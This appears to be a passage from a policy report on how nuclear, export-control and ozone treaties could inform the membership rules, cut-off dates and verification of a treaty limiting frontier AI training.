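A state that joins the Antarctic Treaty today can still earn a vote, at least in principle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is also open to every state, but it allows members to keep nuclear weapons only if they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the first states signed it. A separate club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), has set common rules for nuclear exports since 1975 and admits a new member only if all existing members agree. The drafters of an AI treaty could copy the cut-off date or the suppliers' club, but a cut-off date would probably work much worse for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

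### Two classes of party

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1967. Five states met this test: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and, since 1964, China.

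The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire a nuclear weapon and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty doesn't require the five to admit inspectors. All parties have the right to share in civilian nuclear technology. This was the main incentive for states without weapons to join.

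A state that joins late must start negotiating its inspection agreement by the day it accedes, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months. A late party to either of the two MIRI-linked AI drafts, by contrast, would face a deadline that had already passed.

Moving the 1967 date would require an amendment. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states, or any other party on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors at the time, could veto it. Even a successful amendment would bind only the parties that ratified it, a protection Romania asked for during the negotiations. Under the 1963 test-ban treaty, by contrast, an amendment can bind parties that voted against it.

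### Why the negotiators chose a date

The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the eighteen-nation disarmament committee, put the cut-off date in their draft treaty of 24 August 1967. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the treaty, explained why in a history that the International Panel on Fissile Materials offers in translation. Without the date, a state could have tested a bomb after the treaty took effect and then claimed the rights of a nuclear power. The date was already nearly eight months past when the draft appeared, so no government could hurry to qualify. No new state had tested a bomb in those months, so the date didn't strip any state of a status it had just gained.

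Both superpowers wanted the number of nuclear states to stay at five. *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020), from the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, explains that the Americans feared a nuclear-armed ally could drag them into a war they couldn't control. After China's first test, Soviet leaders realised that several nuclear powers might soon border their territory. Experts thought Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, India and others would be technically able to build a bomb within ten years.

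The words "or other nuclear explosive device" also kept states from acquiring a weapon by building a nuclear explosive for peaceful use. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and reservoirs with nuclear explosions, and India and Brazil argued that states without weapons should be free to build devices for such work. The drafters refused because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. Instead, they promised that nuclear powers would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available cheaply. Timerbaev reports that no government ever officially asked for this.

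States without nuclear weapons obtained more changes to the text than the signatories of the test ban had. The August draft mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed a disarmament article listing specific steps, and the superpowers accepted the article but removed the list. Mexico, Romania, Brazil and Nigeria also pressed for a duty to help other parties with civilian nuclear technology, and largely got it. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, regarded these concessions as a ransom for signatures. The cut-off date stayed unchanged in the final text.

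### The states that stayed outside

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, though outside experts generally believe it has them. All three could join the NPT, but only as non-nuclear states, which would mean giving up any nuclear weapons they have and accepting inspections.

India objected that the treaty let five states enlarge their arsenals while forbidding everyone else to start one. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* points out that recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state would mean amending the 1967 date. The charge of discrimination was fair, but only part of India's reason for staying out. *NPT@50*, a study of 1968 Indian government papers by the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, found that officials also wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. India had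 decided against the treaty before the superpowers presented their final joint draft.

A later cut-off date might have admitted India, but it would also have given every other capable government time to test a bomb. The drafters could have created a third class for states that had nuclear weapons but agreed to limits on them. They did not, so three nuclear-armed states have never accepted the treaty's duty to negotiate disarmament or its ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

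### Who joined as a state without weapons

The treaty took effect in March 1970 with 46 parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) counts 97 at the end of 1975 and 141 at the end of 1990, and there are now about 190. Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland all joined as non-nuclear states, and none has built a bomb. This is the best evidence that the cut-off worked. American military protection probably explains part of the allies' restraint, but Sweden and Switzerland were neutral.

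Joining was a hard decision for these governments. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes Australian atomic energy officials who were confident that they could build a weapon "on short notice". Their prime minister opposed a 25-year commitment to give up that option without knowing what would happen in the region. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified only after India's 1974 test. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a study of Canadian and American policy, found that the test strengthened the treaty's supporters in both countries and that both governments then used threats to pressure states that had not ratified.

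South Africa built a small number of bombs in the 1970s and 1980s but never exploded one. It dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and IAEA inspectors then checked its account of the programme. The end of apartheid and of the Cold War in southern Africa probably explain the decision to disarm better than the treaty does, but the treaty's 1967 cut-off date did prevent South Africa from joining while keeping its weapons.

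The 1967 cut-off date allowed France and China to join the NPT as nuclear-weapon states, and both did so in 1992. As the IAEA recounts, France had called the test-ban treaty discriminatory and considered the NPT an agreement to disarm countries that had no arms. It nevertheless promised to behave exactly like a party to the NPT. China had also called the NPT discriminatory and refused to sign it. The founders could wait because the treaty had never required France or China to disarm, and neither could vote on amendments until it joined.

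The treaty also left a gap for states that joined. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that a party could legally come close to building a bomb and then withdraw. North Korea's later withdrawal is one reason Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up its chips.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 but failed to agree on an eight-page final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to a decision because he saw no consensus.

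Viet said several sections caused difficulties, but that the wording on Iran was a very important reason for the failure. The draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on keeping this statement and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. Many other governments wanted the conference to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

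According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), by the last day the drafters had also removed concerns about North Korea and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, the arms treaty that had expired in February. The parties still did not agree on the weakened text.

The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. The parties last adopted one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues from this record that review conferences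 shouldn't focus on regional issues, even if they can't ignore them.

None of these failures changed anyone's legal obligations, and earlier conferences, including those in 1980 and 1990, had also ended without a document. But the latest dispute is damaging for a treaty with two classes of members. Iran accused two nuclear-armed states, one with privileged status under the treaty and one outside it, of bombing the inspected facilities of a party without nuclear weapons. Whatever they think of Iran's conduct, governments that gave up nuclear weapons in return for security may wonder how much security they got.

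### Seven suppliers meet in London

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water for India's nuclear programme. A group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, already decided which goods required IAEA safeguards. But it did not cover the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel, and France, a major exporter outside the NPT, was not a member.

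The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear suppliers over a large public conference, probably because a small meeting would be easier to manage, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States met secretly in London in April 1975. American officials had included the Soviet Union from the outset and planned to reassure it that the group would later admit some Soviet allies.

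France was the hardest to persuade. It feared that the meeting would look like a cartel of the nuclear "haves", and that the other suppliers would isolate it or push it into policies it disliked. Without France, West Germany would not take part and Japan probably wouldn't either. Kissinger therefore agreed that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential.

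France soon used the protection it had won to oppose Canada's call for full-scope safeguards, under which a customer would have to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors before buying anything. France argued that this would amount to imposing the NPT on its customers, and the United States did not press the point. The guidelines agreed in November 1975 required inspections only for the goods sold and anything made with them. They also required restraint in selling the most sensitive technology. The guidelines were common policies for each government to apply and had no force in international law.

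A club of AI chip suppliers could face a similar choice. If the Dutch government refused to join unless existing contracts were exempt, the other members might have to accept, because they could not replace ASML. The exemption could cover years of deliveries and repairs.

### From seven governments to 48

The group soon grew, but its rules did not become stricter until after the Cold War. In 1977 the Carter administration tried to introduce full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany again refused, and France talked of leaving. The members did agree to let the IAEA publish their guidelines, partly to answer complaints from developing countries about a secret cartel. The IAEA published them in February 1978, and the group then stopped meeting.

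The suppliers resumed meeting after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1992 they published a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The first guidelines had omitted these goods, and by 1979 British officials had found that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was trying to buy electrical equipment for uranium centrifuges. The suppliers also finally adopted full-scope safeguards.

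The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* lists the year each member joined. It gives 1974 for the founders, a year before they first met, and 1978 for several states that had begun attending in 1976.

| Year of entry | Current members | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, UK, US | 7 |
| 1978 | Australia, Belgium, Czech Republic, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Sweden, Switzerland | 16 |
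| 1980–89 | Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Spain | 26 |
| 1990–97 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Latvia, New Zealand, Romania, South Africa, South Korea, Ukraine | 35 |
| 2000–09 | Belarus, China, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Türkiye | 46 |
| 2012–13 | Mexico, Serbia | 48 |

Ten of today's members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group joined in the 1980s, when the group wasn't meeting. They could join because membership largely meant applying published rules at home. The group now has more members than any other multilateral export control group, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

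When a government applies, the members consider five factors:

- whether it can supply the controlled goods or lies on a route through which they pass
- whether it follows the guidelines
- whether its domestic law enforces export controls
- whether it belongs to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone or an equivalent agreement, and complies with it
- whether it supports wider efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction

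An applicant to the Nuclear Suppliers Group must already have declared that it follows the group's guidelines, but the declaration gives it no rights in the group. Satisfying all five membership factors does not entitle it to join either, because every member must agree.

The list combines two aims that can conflict. A supplier outside the group can sell what members refuse to sell, which is a reason to admit all suppliers. But since each member can block decisions, the group also has reason to admit only governments committed to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, traces the argument over the group's purpose to this conflict.

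### India's waiver and application

Full-scope safeguards cut India off from most nuclear trade, because India would not open its military facilities to inspectors. The United States spent three years trying to change this. On 6 September 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to permit nuclear trade with India. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to testing. The association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* reports that several members were reluctant, but none blocked the decision.

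The waiver gave India something like the intermediate status that the NPT lacks. India could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, though it got no say in the rules. Critics thought the waiver rewarded a government for having stayed outside the treaty. States such as Sweden had given up the option of building nuclear weapons in order to get nuclear trade on good terms, and India now had much of that trade without giving up its weapons.

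Before India applied for membership, the Carnegie Endowment (2016) urged the group to adopt a policy on admitting countries outside the NPT. It argued that the group's purpose had been unclear since the waiver, and that some members wanted India in for reasons unrelated to controlling nuclear trade. The members had not agreed on a policy when India and Pakistan applied in May 2016. China led the opposition at that year's meeting in Seoul, arguing that applicants must belong to the NPT. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also says the two bids failed because the countries were outside the treaty. Neither country is among the group's 48 members.

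India's supporters could point to France, which sat in the group for seventeen years before it joined the NPT. France's membership does show that a supplier outside the treaty could be worth having in the group. But France already counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the 1967 test and could have joined the NPT with its weapons at any time, which India cannot do.

If India joined, it could veto Pakistan's application, so Pakistan's friends have a reason to oppose India unless both enter together. The group could weaken this objection by admitting new members without the right to block later applicants, but all 48 members would have to accept that change too.

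The consensus rule has preserved whatever standard the group had at the time. Until the 1990s that standard was weak, because a single exporter could block a requirement for full-scope safeguards. After the members adopted the requirement, any exception needed every government's consent, which probably helped reluctant members get promises from India in 2008. The same rule has kept India out since 2016. If a majority could have admitted India, the group might have dropped the NPT condition within a few years, but it would also have gained a supplier it currently can't bind. No government has joined since Serbia in 2013.

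### Choosing the event to date

An AI treaty modelled on the NPT might let states that had reached a certain capability by a fixed date continue frontier training, while all others accepted a lower limit. The NPT's drafters could base their cut-off on a nuclear explosion, which happens at one moment, usually on a government's orders, and which other states can often detect. A cut-off would be harder to define for frontier models, which take months to train and are usually developed by companies.

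| Event to date | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a training run above a compute threshold | The developer can estimate and record the total | The records are private, and a later claim may be hard to check |
| Passing a test of what a model can do | It measures the capability itself | Developers can train for the test, and results depend on how testers run it |
| Releasing a model | Everyone can see it | It rewards early release and misses models that companies keep private |
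| Owning a number of advanced chips | Inspectors can count chips and compare sales records | Owning chips does not prove that anyone has trained a frontier model |

A completed training run seems the closest equivalent to a nuclear test, but a treaty would also have to specify which state the run counted for. If an American company trained a model in the United Arab Emirates using chips owned by a Saudi fund, all three governments could claim to have qualified. The drafters could count only the state where the chips were, which would be easier to inspect, but this would encourage governments to attract foreign data centres before the cut-off date.

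Exceptions for useful work would need the same care as exceptions for peaceful nuclear explosions. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would let the council approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, if two-thirds of its members agreed and the agency's director-general judged the runs safe. If such a run also gave its host state privileged status, a government could use a medical project to gain that status.

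### How a race could start before the date

A permanent right to train when others may not would give a government a much stronger incentive to build a frontier model than a vote would. Suppose negotiators announced a cut-off date six months ahead and required a completed run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Since 29,000 H100 chips could finish such a run in a hundred days, 16,000 could do it in about 180. With a year's notice, 8,000 would be enough. A government that didn't own that many could rent them or invite a company to use its territory. By contrast, very few governments in 1967 could have built and exploded a nuclear bomb in six months.

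Choosing a date in the past, as the NPT's drafters did, would prevent states from racing to qualify after the announcement. It would also exclude any state that reached the threshold between the chosen date and the announcement. Eight months is a short time in nuclear weapons development, but several AI developers could train new models in that time. A state that reached the threshold in the seventh month would have to give up a right it was already using, and would probably fight for a later date.

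Governments might also begin racing as soon as they expected talks, before anyone had proposed a date. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by agreeing to freeze large training runs during the talks. The nuclear powers suspended tests during the Geneva talks, but only until 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. An AI freeze would be harder to verify from a distance than a suspension of nuclear tests, so it would need some of the inspections that the treaty was supposed to establish.

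The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* uses a cut-off date to classify models, not to give some states privileges. Further training of any model that existed before the treaty took effect would count as post-training, which would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new training run. A company that expected the treaty to take effect in a year would have a reason to finish its largest model before then. The drafters would therefore need a freeze before the treaty took effect, even though all states would face the same limits afterwards.

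### How quickly the list would age

Nearly six decades after the cut-off, only four countries outside the NPT's list of five have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The treaty can be useful without them, though each has made the world more dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* cites these cases as failures of the NPT and compares one superintelligence built outside a treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that comparison is right, an AI treaty could not safely leave out even one state able to build superintelligence.

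An AI list would miss far more states, and sooner. The NPT took effect a little over three years after its cut-off date. If an AI treaty took as long, and algorithms kept improving by the factor of three a year that Scher and colleagues cite, the ability that had required 10²⁶ FLOP on the cut-off date would then require only

10²⁶ ÷ 3³·² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

About 860 H100 chips could perform that many operations in a hundred days, and the rent would fall from $174 million to about $5 million. A new developer would need access to the better algorithms, but faster chips would reduce the cost further.

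The capabilities of the states on the list would change too. A bomb from 1967 can still destroy a city, so France's status still matched its capability even while it stayed outside the NPT. A model that qualified a state for its place in an AI treaty could be obsolete in two years, and the company that trained it could move abroad or go bankrupt. The state would keep the right to train frontier models even after it no longer had anyone able to do so.

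Naming states from an older list would avoid a race, but it could give power to the wrong states. *If Anyone Builds It* would guarantee seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the same five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to compete for elected seats, although an AI treaty would depend much more on their control of the chip supply than on French or British nuclear weapons.

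Drafters who still wanted a privileged class could make its status temporary. The NPT required its parties to decide by majority, after 25 years, how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states lost their chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. An AI treaty could let special training rights expire every three years unless a majority of all parties renewed them. The United States and China would probably resist giving other states that power, but a permanent list would soon leave out states whose developers had caught up.

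## From COCOM to Wassenaar: admitting former adversaries

The Soviet Union belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group from its first meeting. In contrast, the United States and its allies founded another suppliers' group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union. They closed it in 1994. Two years later, all its former members joined Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers many of the same goods under much weaker rules. Governments that restrict chip exports to China could one day consider a similar change, to a group that includes China and has weaker rules.

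### How COCOM worked

COCOM eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty created it. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes a staff of about twenty in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, where delegates met every week.

COCOM's members kept three lists of controlled goods, covering nuclear items, weapons, and industrial equipment with military uses. They had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, and they argued most about the industrial list. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc or China as an exception had to tell all the other members in advance, and any of them could veto the sale. Several neutral countries, including Sweden and Switzerland, cooperated without joining.

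Scholars disagree about why governments accepted such a strict rule. The US Congress tied Marshall Plan aid to compliance, which suggests that Washington forced its allies to cooperate. But Michael Mastanduno, whose account Lipson calls widely accepted, argues that the Europeans never believed the threat to cut off aid, because the United States wanted their economies to recover more than it wanted export controls. In his view, the Korean War persuaded them that the controls were necessary.

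COCOM had no means of punishing a member or a company, as the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair showed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The sellers falsely described the equipment as simpler models that needed no COCOM approval. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

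Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in 1987, about four years after the first machines arrived. Japan barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year and increased the penalties in its export law. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, and excluded their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. The most effective punishment came from one member with a large market. A club of chip suppliers could come to rely on the United States in the same way, which would work poorly if the company at fault were American.

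### Closing one club and opening another

On 16 November 1993 the 17 members agreed to close COCOM, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They worried about losing exports and about holding back market reforms in former communist countries, and many of them thought the United States dominated the committee. The American delegation traced the closure to a meeting between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, but the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded it.

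The members still wanted some export controls, partly because the 1991 Gulf War had revealed how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced. They expected to have a replacement ready when COCOM closed but took more than two years to agree on one. In the meantime, each government applied the old lists at its own discretion, an arrangement some called "NoCom".

Russia's contracts to sell submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft to Iran caused much of the delay. In December 1994 the United States reportedly wanted to start the new group without Russia. The European members refused because they thought a group without such a large arms exporter would be neither effective nor legitimate. The United States dropped its opposition in June 1995, and Russia joined the talks that September with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history.

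The opening meeting in April 1996 broke down over "undercutting", which means one member approving a sale that another has refused. The other delegations wanted a government to report such a sale when it issued the licence, but Russia wanted to wait until the sale was complete. The United States would not set up the secretariat until Russia gave way, which it did in July. The arrangement then began with 33 members.

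### The rules compared

The new rules are in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), which, like COCOM's rules, are not a treaty.

| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named state; weapons build-ups that threaten stability |
| Who decides on a sale | All members, for exceptional sales to the targets | The exporting government |
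| Veto over another member's sale | Yes | No |
| Notice to other members | Before the sale | After refusing a sale, and after approving certain sales that another member refused |
| Changing the lists | Unanimity | Consensus |
| New members | The United States and its allies | Any state that meets the criteria, if all members agree |

Suppose Canada refuses in January to license the sale of a sensitive machine tool to a buyer outside the Wassenaar group. It has up to 60 days to tell the other members. Italy may still approve an essentially identical sale in June, and it then has 60 days to report the approval. By the time Canada hears in August, the machine may already have arrived. Under COCOM, Canada could have stopped Italy from selling the same machine to the Soviet Union.

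Both groups required all their members to agree on changes to the lists. In COCOM, disagreement over a sale also kept a listed item from going to a target country, whereas a Wassenaar member can sell even if other members disagree.

Only half the members submitted data on dual-use exports for the first exchange, in September 1996. The Arms Control Association noted that Russia, Ukraine, Slovakia and Bulgaria reportedly lacked the necessary laws, but those four account for only some of the missing reports. Participation had improved substantially by March 1997.

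### Whether Russia's entry weakened the rules

The veto over exceptional sales ended with COCOM in March 1994, nearly eighteen months before Russia joined the talks. The 17 allies could have kept it but chose not to. Japan and the European members were much less concerned about Iran than the United States was, and France and Germany resisted naming Iran or Iraq as targets. A footnote to the Initial Elements records that France, Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help in selecting goods. France had belonged to COCOM, so former adversaries were not the only reluctant members.

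Russia's expected membership probably had some effect on the new group's rules before it joined. The Clinton administration had planned from the start to include COCOM's former targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. The United States would hardly have let Russia veto American exports, so a group that included Russia could not have kept COCOM's veto. Lipson adds that members did not want to seek unanimous approval from thirty or more governments for each sale.

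The loss of a common threat still seems to explain the 1996 rules better. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also included Moscow, yet it tightened its rules in 1992. Its members all wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, but Wassenaar's members had no comparable agreement on who should be allowed to buy tanks or machine tools.

Lipson hoped that membership itself would change how governments behaved. He thought it could be worth admitting countries with poor export controls, because officials who met regularly might come to share standards. Russia's conduct since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 counts against that hope, though few clubs would have worked normally during such a war.

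### Membership and deadlock since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members. India joined in December 2017, while its application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group was stalled. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a member must either belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or act in accordance with it, and India could meet the second, looser condition. China, which had led the opposition to India in the nuclear group, had no vote in Wassenaar.

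China has never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 1994 the chairman of the founding talks had a mandate to discuss later membership with Beijing. Japan reportedly hoped that China would be a founding member, but the United States did not expect it. The negotiators also listed Taiwan as a possible member, but it has not joined either. A group meant to control advanced technology therefore includes neither Taiwan, the main producer of AI chips, nor China, the country whose access to those chips most worries Washington.

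Since 2022 the members' main difficulty has been that Russia can veto additions to the lists. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that a Russian veto blocked agreement on several new items during 2025. Russia has also kept Montenegro out of the group, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*.

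The latest plenary with published results met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. Members revised the controls on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed those on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They admitted no new state, and the statement lists no new controls on AI chips or quantum computers. The next plenary is due in December 2026, on the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

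In January 2024, some American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or continuing without its involvement, according to a think-tank analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), which called the idea "Wassenaar minus one". Exclusion would be difficult because the Initial Elements contain no expulsion procedure and require consensus for every decision, so Russia could presumably block its own removal.

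### Chip and quantum controls outside the consensus

Members have instead adopted the blocked controls in their own laws. The European Union faced a legal obstacle because its common export list may include only goods that member states have committed to control under an international regime or treaty. In May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments on the items blocked in Wassenaar. The European Commission then added quantum computers and very powerful chips to the list in a new group of EU-only entries, the "500 series".

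The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a further expansion that took effect on 20 November 2026. The EU measures a chip by its total processing performance:

peak operations per second, in trillions × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The 2025 rules already covered chips scoring 6,000 or more. The new rules add data-centre chips scoring between 1,600 and 6,000 if their density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A chip with a score of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6.0, so exporters now need a licence for it. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble a large cluster from smaller but efficient chips.

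Russia's veto has not preserved its access to these goods. EU sanctions prohibit sales to Russia of anything on the common list, with some exceptions, so the ban automatically extended to the new entries.

Other countries are adopting similar controls. Norway normally copies the EU's list, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) expects it to do so again. South Korea added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its own list in September 2026, though Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes the country's updates to decisions of the multilateral regimes. The US Commerce Department has begun to recognise equivalent controls in other countries, which CFISS describes as a first step towards ad hoc agreements among like-minded states. CFISS also reports that adding a new technology to the Wassenaar list can take up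 to three years.

Governments can act faster this way, but they lose the advantage of a single list. György Molnár, who heads the Wassenaar secretariat, called the lists a "public good" that any country may use, and the group holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). A country that copies the Wassenaar list will miss controls found only in EU or national law. Exporters also have to check several lists, and a buyer can look for a supplier in the country with the shortest one.

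### A club against China or a club with China

Members of a COCOM for AI chips could withhold chips from China without its consent and share intelligence about Chinese buyers, but they could not limit what Chinese companies trained on the chips they already had. A treaty that included China could limit training in both China and the United States, but China would have to accept the rules and would expect a say in decisions.

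If the suppliers formed a club against China and later admitted it, they would have to give up much of what made the club strict. China would not join a group that still named it as the target, and the other members would no longer hold a veto over sales to it. If the group kept deciding by consensus, China could block new items on the control list, as Russia does in Wassenaar. Some suppliers might also take China's admission as a sign that the danger had passed and press for more exports.

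The Soviet Union negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States while COCOM was still operating, and accepted both without getting a seat in COCOM or an end to its controls. The United States and China could likewise agree on limits to frontier training while the chip suppliers kept a separate export-control group. China might demand more chips in return for signing, but the suppliers could offer specific exports in exchange for specific inspections without giving China a vote on which exports they control.

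Drafters of a treaty that included China should also decide what happens when members can't agree. Scher and colleagues' draft repeats Wassenaar's weakness in one respect, because an emergency tightening of the training limit lapses unless the council approves it. The limit could instead fall each year on a fixed schedule unless every council member agreed to postpone the cut. That would be closer to COCOM, where disagreement left the restriction in place. Founders would take a larger risk by signing, so they might insist on a higher starting limit.

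Reporting refusals would need similar care. During the Wassenaar talks, one report said that Russia wanted to use other members' refusals as sales leads. If members of an AI treaty told one another which customers they had refused chips, a rival supplier could approach those customers. The secretariat could instead keep refusals confidential and tell a government only whether another member had already turned down the customer it was considering.

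## The Montreal Protocol: from 24 states to every state

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, became stricter as more states joined, whereas the rules became weaker when the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM and more states took part. On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed a text that would halve their use of the main group of chemicals by the end of the 1990s. By 2009 every state had joined, and the parties had agreed to stop nearly all production of those chemicals. They used trade penalties, extra time to comply and money to bring others in. An AI treaty could use the same tools, but it is hard to tell which of them worked, and governments may find frontier AI much harder to replace than a refrigerant.

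### Who made the chemicals and who signed first

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, expand plastic foam and clean electronic parts. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The 1987 protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, made about a quarter. The United States and the European Community each used roughly 30 per cent of the world total.

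Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that for some countries, including the United States, it was worth acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. The estimated return was about 65 for every 1 spent, compared with only 0.35 for a state in the ten-state example. Even if the estimate of the benefits was ten times too high, the United States had no reason to wait for others.

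*The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, by Sandler and Murdoch, found that countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s were entirely consistent with self-interest. National income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in cuts between countries. So the first members could begin without solving the free-rider problem, though that doesn't explain why poorer countries later joined a much stricter treaty.

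The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the negotiations, and any government could attend. High-income countries did most of the bargaining, and Dugoua (2021) describes them as the Protocol's negotiators, but eight of the 24 states that signed on the first day were developing countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Mexico and Venezuela. Mexico was also the first state to ratify. The Climate Leadership Council, in *An International Climate Success Story*, cites the Protocol as proof that a treaty can start with a few key partners and expand. That is fair, but nobody had kept the other countries out, so one that joined late could not complain, as India did about the NPT, that a cut-off date had put it in a lower class.

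The negotiators also adjusted the text for particular holdouts. One clause, written for the Soviet Union, let a country that had already started building CFC plants under a national plan add the plants' output to its 1986 baseline. The Soviet Union signed in December 1987. Another clause let members of the European Community meet their consumption limits jointly.

### Eleven ratifications and two-thirds of consumption

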